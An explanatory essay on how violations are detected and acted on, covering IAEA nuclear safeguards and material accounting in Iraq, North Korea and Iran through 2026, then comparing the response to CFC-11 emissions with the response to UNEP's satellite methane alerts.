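Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium raises its share of uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element that differs in weight) that sustains a chain reaction. Measuring that share in a particle shows how far the uranium has been enriched. A plant that is supposed to make power station fuel, at about 4 per cent uranium-235, should not have dust at 60 per cent. The physicist Marvin Miller, quoted in Cochran's (2005) *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, thought that this method dramatically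 improved the IAEA's ability after 1995 to detect secret production of bomb-grade uranium in declared plants.

The methods cover one another's weaknesses. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state might hide the removal of nuclear material, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. A radiation measurement can detect dummy fuel that a count might miss. Borrowed material passes the measurement because it is real, but cameras may record it being moved into the plant.

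If inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the state to explain it. The IAEA counts a large gap in the nuclear material accounts, a tampered seal, or a refusal to let inspectors in as a possible anomaly. If refusals didn't count, a state that was cheating could do best by showing inspectors nothing.

An unresolved case goes to the agency's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and decides by vote, with no veto. The board can find a state in non-compliance, demand that it remedy the breach, and report it to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any permanent member can veto them.

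### How much material, and how soon?

Inspectors can't track every gram, so the IAEA plans its work around the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. The agency also sets timeliness goals for how soon it should detect the removal of that amount, based roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb.

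| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

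The estimates assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The goals can be longer in a country where the IAEA has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the IAEA's own estimate of how quickly a state could make the parts. He calculated that in 1945 the laboratory at Los Alamos had made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argued that even immediate detection would leave too little time for diplomacy, and that IAEA staff could not finish a report to the board before the parts were ready. The time condition for preventing harm would not be met, because the decision alone would take longer than the time available.

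He also thought the IAEA's significant quantities were about eight times too large. This criticism is less damaging than it sounds, because it rests on his group's lowest estimate, 1 kilogram of plutonium, which is for a highly skilled weapon-maker who is content with a small explosion. For a beginner who wants an explosion equivalent to 20,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly the size of the one at Nagasaki, the group's estimate is 6 kilograms. The IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms includes an allowance for losses in manufacture.

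### Material unaccounted for

To check whether anything is missing, accountants calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,900 and finds 560 in stock at the end. The material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kilograms, or five significant quantities of 8 kilograms each.

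Any material unaccounted for (MUF) would be alarming in a store of sealed fuel assemblies, because the assemblies can be counted. But a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium, so its accountants have to measure liquids and powders. Every measurement has some error, and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2 per cent of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent at a plutonium reprocessing plant, and 25 per cent at a separate waste store.

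At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kilograms. If that is the standard deviation of the material unaccounted for (MUF), a plant where no one diverts any plutonium will still show a shortfall of 40 kilograms or more in about three years out of ten.

With a standard deviation of 80 kilograms, the inspectorate has to set its alarm threshold at about 132 kilograms, or 1.645 standard deviations above zero, to keep false alarms at 5 per cent. A loss of exactly 132 kilograms would then raise the alarm only half the time, because the measured loss is as likely to be below the true loss as above it. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, the true loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which brings it to about 263 kilograms.

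| Plutonium removed in a year | Significant quantities | Chance that the annual account raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

For one bomb's worth of plutonium, the annual account is therefore hardly more informative than a random alarm. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports that Miller did the same calculation in 1990 for Japan's large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho and got 246 kilograms. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, noted that the IAEA once used this formula to set a realistic target for its inspectors but later dropped the target. He suspected the agency found the numbers embarrassing.

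Lyman also proposed that inspectors accept more false alarms, as airports did after the attacks of September 2001. The benefit would be limited. Even if the inspectorate tolerated a false alarm in one year out of five, a loss would have to reach about 200 kilograms for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it from the account.

### Narrowing the gap

More frequent accounting helps more. If the plant closes its books every month, each account covers about 667 kilograms, and a 1 per cent error is 6.7 kilograms. The smallest detectable theft within one month is then about 22 kilograms. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, give an honest plant a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that yearly chance to 5 per cent raises the smallest detectable theft to about 29 kilograms.

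That is a ninth of the annual figure, though still more than three significant quantities. A thief could also take a little every month. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel out over the year, and the accounts would expose a total loss of about 76 kilograms. If the same faulty scale distorts every month's result, the errors add up, and the figure returns to 263 kilograms. Monthly accounts also require the operator to measure the contents of the pipes and tanks while the plant is running, which is harder than during an annual shutdown.

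The annual account relies on weighing the plutonium, while seals and cameras monitor the limited number of ways it could leave the building. Suppose that seals and cameras would detect 80 per cent of attempts to remove 8 kilograms, and the annual account would detect 6 per cent. If the two fail independently, together they would detect 81 per cent. Most of the protection against a small theft therefore has to come from seals, cameras and on-site inspectors.

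Critics doubt that this is enough. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas concluded in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that the agency still could not confidently detect the loss of many bombs' worth of material in time. The project wanted governments to halt the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants, a rule that would make up for what the instruments can't do.

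When measurements do reveal a gap in the accounts, somebody has to insist on an explanation. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, which opened in 1988, the MUF had grown to about 69 kilograms by 1994. The operator said the powder was stuck inside its equipment, which was plausible, but it could measure the residue only to within about 15 per cent. The IAEA therefore couldn't rule out that 8 kilograms had gone missing. It asked the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which staff handled the plutonium, and the operator refused. For years nobody had made the operator explain the gap, and it shut the plant and cleaned it out only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the gap public. This cost 100 million dollars, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kilograms.

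Material accounting worked better at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant. In 2005 a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were faulty, and the first warning came only after eight months, when the operator's safeguards department found that its figures for incoming material no longer matched.

### Iraq: the buildings next door

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. By the 1980s, inspectors checked its declared nuclear material about twice a year and found all of it in place. Most of it was fuel for research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad.

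After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Inspectors soon discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, much of it with giant electromagnets. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying this equipment away. Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings the agency had been inspecting.

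The accounts had been right about the material they covered, but the rules had confined inspectors to that material. When governments negotiated the standard safeguards agreement around 1970, those without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would disrupt their power industries or reveal commercial secrets. According to the lecture slides *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, the agreement therefore limited the IAEA to the minimum of information and mainly to a few "strategic points" in declared plants. Inspectors also got used to not asking too many questions, though the slides mention exceptions such as Taiwan.

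After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began preparing to divert its declared nuclear fuel for use in a bomb. Inspections were months apart, so it might have had time to do this undetected. Allied bombing in January 1991 ended the plan.

The IAEA's board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, and the Security Council backed the finding. Inspectors then destroyed the remaining equipment and buildings of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, and the American search after the 2003 invasion found no evidence that Iraq had revived it. Inspectors had unlimited access, and the Council supported them with sanctions and the threat of force, but only because Iraq had just lost a war.

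The general remedy was the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places and take environmental samples at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already on the site. Adopting a protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought one into force.

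Even with these rights, secret plants are hard to find. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium a year would need about 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power. The centrifuges run in a vacuum, so leaks mostly draw air in and let little uranium out. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards admitted the protocol could not ensure that the agency would find every undeclared site.

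### North Korea: the samples that didn't match

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation in 1990. That amount is about a ninetieth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and dated the plutonium in them by measuring its americium content. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so any in a sample has built up since then. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays within one year, 9 per cent within two and 14 per cent within three. If North Korea had separated its plutonium all at once, every sample should have given the same age. Instead, the samples indicated at least three separate operations between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium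 also didn't match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same fuel.

North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but the samples couldn't show whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms. The inspectors might have found out at two sites that they believed were waste stores. American satellite pictures, which the IAEA showed to its board, suggested that workers had tried to disguise one of them. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection, which its safeguards agreements had always allowed but which it had hardly ever used.

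North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April 1993 the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but did not impose sanctions. A year later North Korea took the fuel out of its reactor so quickly that inspectors could no longer use it to work out the reactor's history.

The United States considered bombing Yongbyon but negotiated instead. Under an October 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze but still had no access to the two waste sites. The agreement collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in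 January 2003 and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006. The Security Council imposed economic sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the board had reported the case.

### Iran, 2002 to 2025

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors visited early the next year, and their samples contained particles of undeclared highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come with second-hand equipment from abroad, and the IAEA later found that this explanation fitted most of its results. But there was no innocent explanation for Iran's hiding nuclear work for eighteen years.

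The board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance because several governments wanted to give European negotiators time. It reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December. Iran continued to enrich uranium for years while the sanctions grew heavier.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, give up most of its enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol, and in return the other parties lifted sanctions. Inspectors could use instruments that measured enrichment continuously, and they could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Monitoring the workshops was a sensible way to guard against small secret plants, since it is easier to track centrifuges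 as they are made than to search a large country for them afterwards. If Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency disagreed about access to a suspicious site, the dispute had to be settled through a set procedure within 24 days.

The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, objecting that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. From 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began to enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and in 2022 it removed many of the IAEA's cameras. The agency could no longer determine how many centrifuges Iran had made, but it still inspected the declared plants almost every day, so it knew the uranium stock well.

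On 12 June 2025 the board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time for failing since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material at several places. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran that morning, and on 22 June the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety. In July Iran suspended cooperation through legislation, which the agency says no state may do on its own.

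The agency estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That stockpile contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

### The inspection talks of 2026

Some inspectors returned in the second half of 2025. TRT World's *IAEA* reports that by November they had carried out about a dozen inspections, but none at the three bombed sites. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections would resume. On 20 November the board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the agreement void the same day, according to a later IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

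A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The intense fighting wound down in April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Grossi said the memorandum explicitly put the nuclear work under IAEA supervision. "This is going to happen," he said of the inspections, according to The Free Press Journal's *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*. Tehran held that inspections would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), and no final deal followed.

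In September the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, over Chinese and Russian objections. When Grossi briefed the Council in October, Russia and China voted against putting the subject on the agenda. They lost 11 to 2 and couldn't block it, because the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes, but either country could veto any new measure against Iran.

This was the position at the start of December 2026:

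- **Access.** Inspectors could work at the Bushehr nuclear power station but had no access to the enrichment plants. They had never seen the new plant at Isfahan and didn't know exactly where it was.
- **Material.** The agency could not verify the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Its goal is to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it had not checked the stock for almost eighteen.
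- **Iran's conditions.** A deputy foreign minister said in mid-November that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and the United States had met Iran's demands, as Asharq Al-Awsat reports. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA must first condemn the attacks, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections*. Iranian officials also fear that inspections would help their enemies choose targets.
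- **The American position.** On 12 November Trump suggested that no deal was needed. His State Department was offering 20 million dollars for information about Iran's nuclear work.

None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that there was no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild the damaged plants. He could say this because the agency still watches the sites from outside. But according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, he told the Security Council that such observation can't replace access. Satellite images can show whether a roof has been repaired, but the uranium would fit in a few dozen containers that nobody could identify from space.

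### Did safeguards fail?

The cases of Iraq, North Korea and Iran partly support both the critics and the defenders of nuclear safeguards. Critics can point out that Iraq deceived the inspectors for a decade, North Korea tested a bomb, and Iran has enough enriched uranium for about ten bombs. Defenders usually reply that the measurements were right and governments failed to act on them.

Iraq comes closest to a failure of detection. Inspectors had very little chance of discovering its secret programme, and it took a war to expose it. Better scales and cameras would not have helped, because governments had written rules that kept inspectors away from the relevant sites. The argument that detection worked and governments failed to act is strongest for North Korea, where samples exposed a false declaration within months. But even there, governments took some effective action. The 1994 freeze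 stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, longer than most sanctions have achieved, although it left the original question about the missing plutonium unanswered.

An exile group made the first public disclosure of Iran's secret nuclear work, which counts against the safeguards of that time. Governments then acted repeatedly, with sanctions, a deal and two bombing campaigns, but their actions often had little to do with what the inspectors reported. The United States restored its sanctions while the agency was reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits, so compliance no longer brought Iran the promised reward. In 2025 the attacks began a day after a finding of non-compliance, and the agency lost track of the uranium as a result.

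Whether the bombing did more good than harm depends on facts nobody outside Iran has. If the uranium is buried under the rubble, the attacks may have delayed a bomb by years. If Iran moved some of it beforehand, a small hidden plant could finish enriching it, and inspectors would have little chance of noticing. A defender of the attacks could add that before June 2025 the inspectors were watching the stock grow and had no power to stop it.

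Three bad cases also give a distorted picture of a system that covers most of the world. In 2025 the IAEA drew safeguards conclusions for 179 states. Most of them have probably never wanted a bomb, and a government that gave up the idea for fear of inspectors would have no reason to announce it, so nobody can count the successes. The three cases did not test the weakness that Miller and Lyman calculated, which is that the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium from a large commercial plant would fall within the measurement error. Iraq and Iran hid plants, and North Korea used a small reactor built for the purpose.

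## Why were CFC-11 warnings acted on and most methane alerts not?

Other people's instruments can detect a gas once it escapes into the air, whereas nuclear inspectors need a government's permission to weigh its plutonium. In 2018, such instruments showed that someone was again releasing large amounts of CFC-11, which damages the ozone layer. Most of the extra emissions stopped within about two years. Since 2023, satellites have found thousands of plumes of methane, which warms the climate, and the United Nations has alerted the governments concerned to more than 5,000 of them. Alerts about roughly seven in eight of the leaking sites get no reply.

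### A gas that declined too slowly

CFC-11 is one of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), man-made gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. Ultraviolet light breaks these gases apart high in the atmosphere, and the fragments destroy the ozone that shields life on the ground from that light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out CFCs. Every country has since ratified it, and a worldwide ban on producing CFCs took effect in 2010. Countries report their production, and by the 2010s the reported total for CFC-11 was close to zero.

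Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks CFC-11, so scientists expected emissions to shrink gradually. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and AGAGE, an international network of stations, measure the gas's concentration in the air. According to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, the concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half.

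The warning was easy to miss because the concentration of CFC-11 in the air never rose. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ultraviolet light destroys 100,000 tonnes of a gas each year while old foam releases 50,000 tonnes. The amount in the air then falls by 50,000 tonnes a year. If a hidden factory adds 25,000 tonnes a year, the amount still falls, but only half as fast. Changes in air circulation can also slow a decline for a while, so one or two odd years would have proved little. But the slowdown lasted, and in 2018 NOAA scientists reported that emissions must have increased.

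Scientists could not tell from the global figures where the gas was coming from. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, some of them describe how they found the source. Most monitoring stations were in North America and Europe and recorded nothing unusual. But two, at Gosan on South Korea's Jeju Island and on the Japanese island of Hateruma, recorded short spikes whenever polluted air arrived from nearby industrial regions. These spikes had grown since 2013.

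The researchers used weather data to simulate where the air in each spike had come from, then worked out which pattern of emissions would best reproduce the readings. Swedish meteorologists had used wind paths in a similar way after Chernobyl. With years of readings, the CFC-11 researchers could estimate amounts as well as directions. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The increase more than doubled the region's emissions and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

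Air samples cannot show which factory released a gas. In 2018, investigators from the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China and found companies still making and using CFC-11. Their reports suggested that some foam makers may have gone back to CFC-11, instead of moving on to newer chemicals, because the supply of the first CFC substitutes, which also harm ozone, was first restricted in 2013.

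### The response to the CFC-11 findings

In their decisions, the treaty's members reminded one another of the duty to report production and the need to fight illegal trade. They also asked their scientific panels where the CFC-11 might be coming from and how to fill the gaps in monitoring. As UNEP describes them, these decisions contained no penalties. Chinese authorities promised to crack down on illegal production.

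In 2019 eastern China emitted 5.0 ± 1.0 thousand tonnes of CFC-11, about 10 thousand tonnes less than its yearly average for 2014–2017 and probably less than before the increase began. Global emissions also dropped sharply between 2018 and 2019. Matt Rigby, who helped trace the gas, told NASA Earth Observatory that it was "pretty incredible" how quickly the treaty's members had acted on the science.

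Emissions of related gases suggest that it is harder to tell how much the public warning of 2018 contributed to the decline in CFC-11 production. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride, and the process also yields another banned gas, CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before its CFC-11 emissions did. CFC-11 production therefore probably declined during 2017 and 2018. If it was already falling in 2017, the 2018 warning cannot have caused the whole decline, although scientists had been discussing the slower fall in atmospheric CFC-11 at conferences since 2016. The researchers say only that the warning and China's response may have prevented a serious delay to the ozone layer's recovery.

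The crackdown also could not recover the CFC-11 already in new foam. By 2019, eastern China's stock of CFC-11 not yet released into the air was up to 112,000 tonnes larger than before 2013.

Some of the increase remains unexplained because there were too few stations. A 2022 NOAA study attributed about 86 per cent of the global rise between 2009–2011 and 2016–2018 to Asia, and found that western and tropical Asia had probably contributed as well as eastern China, but it could estimate emissions only for broad regions. The treaty's success in this case depended partly on the main sources being near monitoring stations on two islands. The scientists who traced the gas think the increase would have remained unexplained if those sources had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south in China, or in India, Russia, South America or most of Africa.

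### Who pays for the stations?

Congress has tasked NOAA with monitoring ozone-depleting gases, as NOAA's *GML Review Response Plan 2026* (2026) notes, but that has not made the funding secure. In spring 2026 the White House budget office withheld $4.28 million meant for the agency's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Colorado, which analyses air samples from around the world. Staff received furlough notices, but the university that employs them withdrew the notices after the money arrived in April, according to CU Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding* (2026).

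The Trump administration's proposed budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would end funding for the sampling network. Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that Congress had rejected a similar plan to close NOAA's research office the year before. In May a House committee approved a 31 per cent cut to science agencies including NOAA and NASA, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). A Senate draft published in November would keep funding roughly level and save the research office (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*, 2026). The laboratory was back at work, but its 2027 budget was still undecided in mid-November.

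Other countries could keep part of the system going. A South Korean university runs the station at Gosan, and a Japanese institute runs the one on Hateruma. But AGAGE, which includes Gosan, relies partly on NASA. Without NOAA's long global record, scientists would also find it harder to notice emissions that needed tracing.

### From a satellite image to an email

Methane is the main component of natural gas. It causes about a third of today's global warming but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting emissions slows warming quickly. It escapes from oil and gas equipment, coal mines, rubbish dumps and farms.

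UNEP launched its Methane Alert and Response System in 2023, at first only for oil and gas. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body separate from the nuclear IAEA, has written a guide for governments that receive the alerts, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, which explains how the alerts are generated.

Some satellites survey large areas and find regions with high methane concentrations, or single plumes of more than 10 tonnes an hour. Others take images with pixels about 30 metres across, sharp enough to trace a plume to a particular facility. Software scans new images for possible plumes, and at least two experts review each one, checking for cloud and smoke and whether the wind direction is plausible. Analysts then use maps and ownership records to work out which company probably runs the site.

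UNEP emails the country concerned, usually one to seven days after the satellite passed over. The message gives the place, time and estimated size of the leak. It goes to a "focal point", an official or agency that the government has chosen to receive the alerts. If there isn't one, UNEP sends it to the country's representative to UNEP and hopes that it reaches someone who can contact the operator. After 30 days UNEP publishes the data, including whether anyone has replied.

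The IEA suggests that governments and companies deal with leaks above 5 tonnes an hour within 30 days, and with smaller ones within 60 or 90. These deadlines are not binding. The IEA also advises governments to give the focal point legal authority to make operators respond to alerts and repair leaks, which suggests that many focal points lack it.

CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists reported the increase, and emissions from eastern China were back to normal a year later. Methane alerts arrive within days, but often no one acts on them.

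### Replies and repairs

UNEP calculates the response rate by dividing the number of sources it has received replies about by the number it has sent alerts about, over twelve months, according to New Energy World. In October 2025 it reported that the rate had risen from 1 per cent to 12 per cent in a year. By then it had sent more than 3,500 alerts to 33 countries and documented 25 cases in ten countries where someone had reduced emissions, according to OGN News. Nineteen of those cases had been documented since November 2024, according to Energi Media's *Fossils’ response to methane leaks improves too slowly*.

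Countries' rates vary widely around the average. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) gives several of the rates for 2025. In June 2026, UNEP set a target for countries to reach 80 per cent by 2030.

| Country | Response rate in 2025 | Distance from the 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Mexico | 100% | Above it |
| Turkmenistan | 21% | 59 points below |
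| United States | 2% | 78 points below |
| All countries | 12% | 68 points below |

The United States received alerts about 350 sources, more than any other country, so its 2 per cent amounts to about seven replies.

By July 2026 the global rate had reached only 13 per cent, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026), but more countries were meeting the target. In a statement of 12 November, UNEP counted 13 countries at 80 per cent or more, nine of them at 100 (Business News This Week, *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions*, 2026). Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya had joined since June. The June count was ten, so one country has presumably dropped out, as can happen with a rolling rate. The global rate can stay low while more countries reach the target because countries with many leaks count for more in it.

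The IEA notes that UNEP counts an alert as answered when the focal point sends information about the leak, whether or not anyone has fixed it. A government could reach a 100 per cent response rate by truthfully reporting that every plume came from routine maintenance. UN News' *Most major methane leak alerts ignored despite climate threat* (2025) described the 12 per cent as alerts that companies and governments were acting on, which is an overstatement.

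*Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, by UNEP's own team (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026), reports that the system had sent alerts about more than 1,500 oil and gas sources. UNEP had received information on the cause and current state of just over 170 of them, about 11 per cent, and counted nearly 25, under 2 per cent, as effectively repaired. The paper gives several reasons why so few were counted as repaired. Most of the plumes that governments and companies explained came from short releases that the rules permitted, such as those from planned work or emergencies. In other cases the operator had made only a temporary fix, or needed months or years to complete a permanent one.

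The number of repairs understates what the system could achieve, because some leaks end without a repair, some repairs are still under way, and operators may fix leaks without telling UNEP. But the explanations come only from those who chose to answer, and the majority who did not may have worse ones.

By November 2026 UNEP had confirmed 46 repairs or closures in 13 countries. Some were simple. In Kazakhstan an operator found a leaking valve by looking, listening and applying soap foam, then repaired it. In Yemen the national oil company found several leaking valves and repaired or replaced some of them with its existing resources. The largest source that stopped in the first half of 2026 was a flare in Iraq, where the operator redirected the gas to a newer facility.

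These cases are a small part of the problem. Baker reports that the first 41 sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023, or roughly 0.35 million tonnes a year. Oil, gas and coal production release 124 million tonnes a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained at record high levels in 2025* (2026), so stopping the 41 sources cut that total by about 0.3 per cent. Even fixing every very large oil and gas leak that satellites detected in 2024 would have prevented only about 5 million tonnes of emissions. Most methane escapes from leaks too small or too scattered for the satellites to detect individually, and finding those requires measurements on the ground.

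### Five differences

At least five differences between the two cases could explain why the CFC-11 warnings led to action and most methane alerts did not.

| | CFC-11 | Methane |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Worldwide ban on production | Mostly a voluntary pledge, with binding rules in some places |
| Money | Treaty fund for developing countries | Scattered aid and philanthropy |
| Number of sources | New production, much of it in one region | More than 1,500 oil and gas sites, besides mines, dumps and farms |
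| Cost of stopping | Foam makers must buy a substitute | Often little or nothing in the long run |
| Who has to act | Above all, one government | Many companies under dozens of governments |

The ban probably mattered a great deal, partly because it gave the measurements a clear meaning. No country was supposed to be making CFC-11 for foam, so strong evidence of new production was strong evidence of a violation, and the treaty's members had a meeting at which to raise it. A methane plume may be legal. The roughly 160 participants in the Global Methane Pledge share the aim of cutting the world's methane emissions by 30 per cent by 2030, but the pledge assigns no particular cut to any of them, so a country with a leaking pipeline has not broken it. In terms of the deterrence condition, satellites have raised the chance of detection far more than the chance of an effective response.

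António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, drew this lesson in June 2026 when he compared methane with the ozone layer and leaded petrol and declared that "the age of voluntary action is over" (UN News, 2026). But a binding treaty isn't necessary to get replies. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico answered every alert in 2025 without a global ban, and Yemen, a poor country divided by civil war, answered nearly all. A treaty may still be necessary to get expensive repairs, which the response rate doesn't measure.

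Money is a weaker explanation. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which richer countries pay into, has helped developing countries, including China, give up CFCs. That makes it easier to insist that they comply. Global Issues' *UN chief* (2026) reports that Guterres also said developing countries need finance and technology to cut methane. A lack of money may explain why Yemen's operator could repair only some of its valves at first, but it cannot explain why the United States answered only 2 per cent of its alerts.

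On net cost alone, methane emissions should have been easier to stop than CFC-11 emissions. If the reports from China are right, foam makers found compliance costly enough that they returned to CFC-11 rather than switch to newer substitutes. Methane is itself a fuel that companies can sell, and in the speech published by UN India, Guterres cites an IEA finding that existing technology could eliminate about 70 per cent of oil and gas methane at low or no net cost. But "no net cost" means that the saved gas eventually covers the cost of the work. A company may first have to build a pipeline or shut down a plant, and it may expect a better return from drilling another well.

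Methane is harder to deal with because it has so many sources. A government can inspect its chemical factories and foam makers more easily than every valve in its oilfields. But Deccan Herald's *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained very high* (2026) reports that ten countries produced about 70 per cent of fossil fuel methane in 2025. Those governments could achieve a great deal without a global treaty.

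The remaining difference is how clear it was who had to act. Once the wind models pointed to eastern China, other countries knew which government to press, and that government had authority over the factories. A methane alert may pass from UNEP to a diplomat, then to a ministry and then to an operator, and each can assume that someone else will deal with it. The IEA found that countries with a focal point answered alerts about nearly a third of their sources, while the 14 countries without one answered alerts about 2 per cent of theirs. Since the overall response rate was 12 per cent, about two thirds of the sources must have been in countries without a focal point.

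Appointing a focal point may not be enough to make a government reply to alerts, because governments that already intend to fix leaks are also more likely to appoint one. The appointment may be a sign of willingness as much as a cause of replies. Canada's replies are hard to explain for the same reason. The country has some of the stricter binding rules on methane and reached the 80 per cent target in 2026, but it also co-hosted UNEP's ministerial meeting on methane that November. Its rules may have produced the replies, or its government may have wanted both the rules and the replies.

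### Why two cases cannot settle it

This comparison covers only two gases, which differ in five ways, so any one of those differences, or several together, could explain the outcome. Even if the ban was decisive for CFC-11, it may have worked only because there were few factories and a fund had already helped pay for the change. A global methane ban with the same wording might fail.

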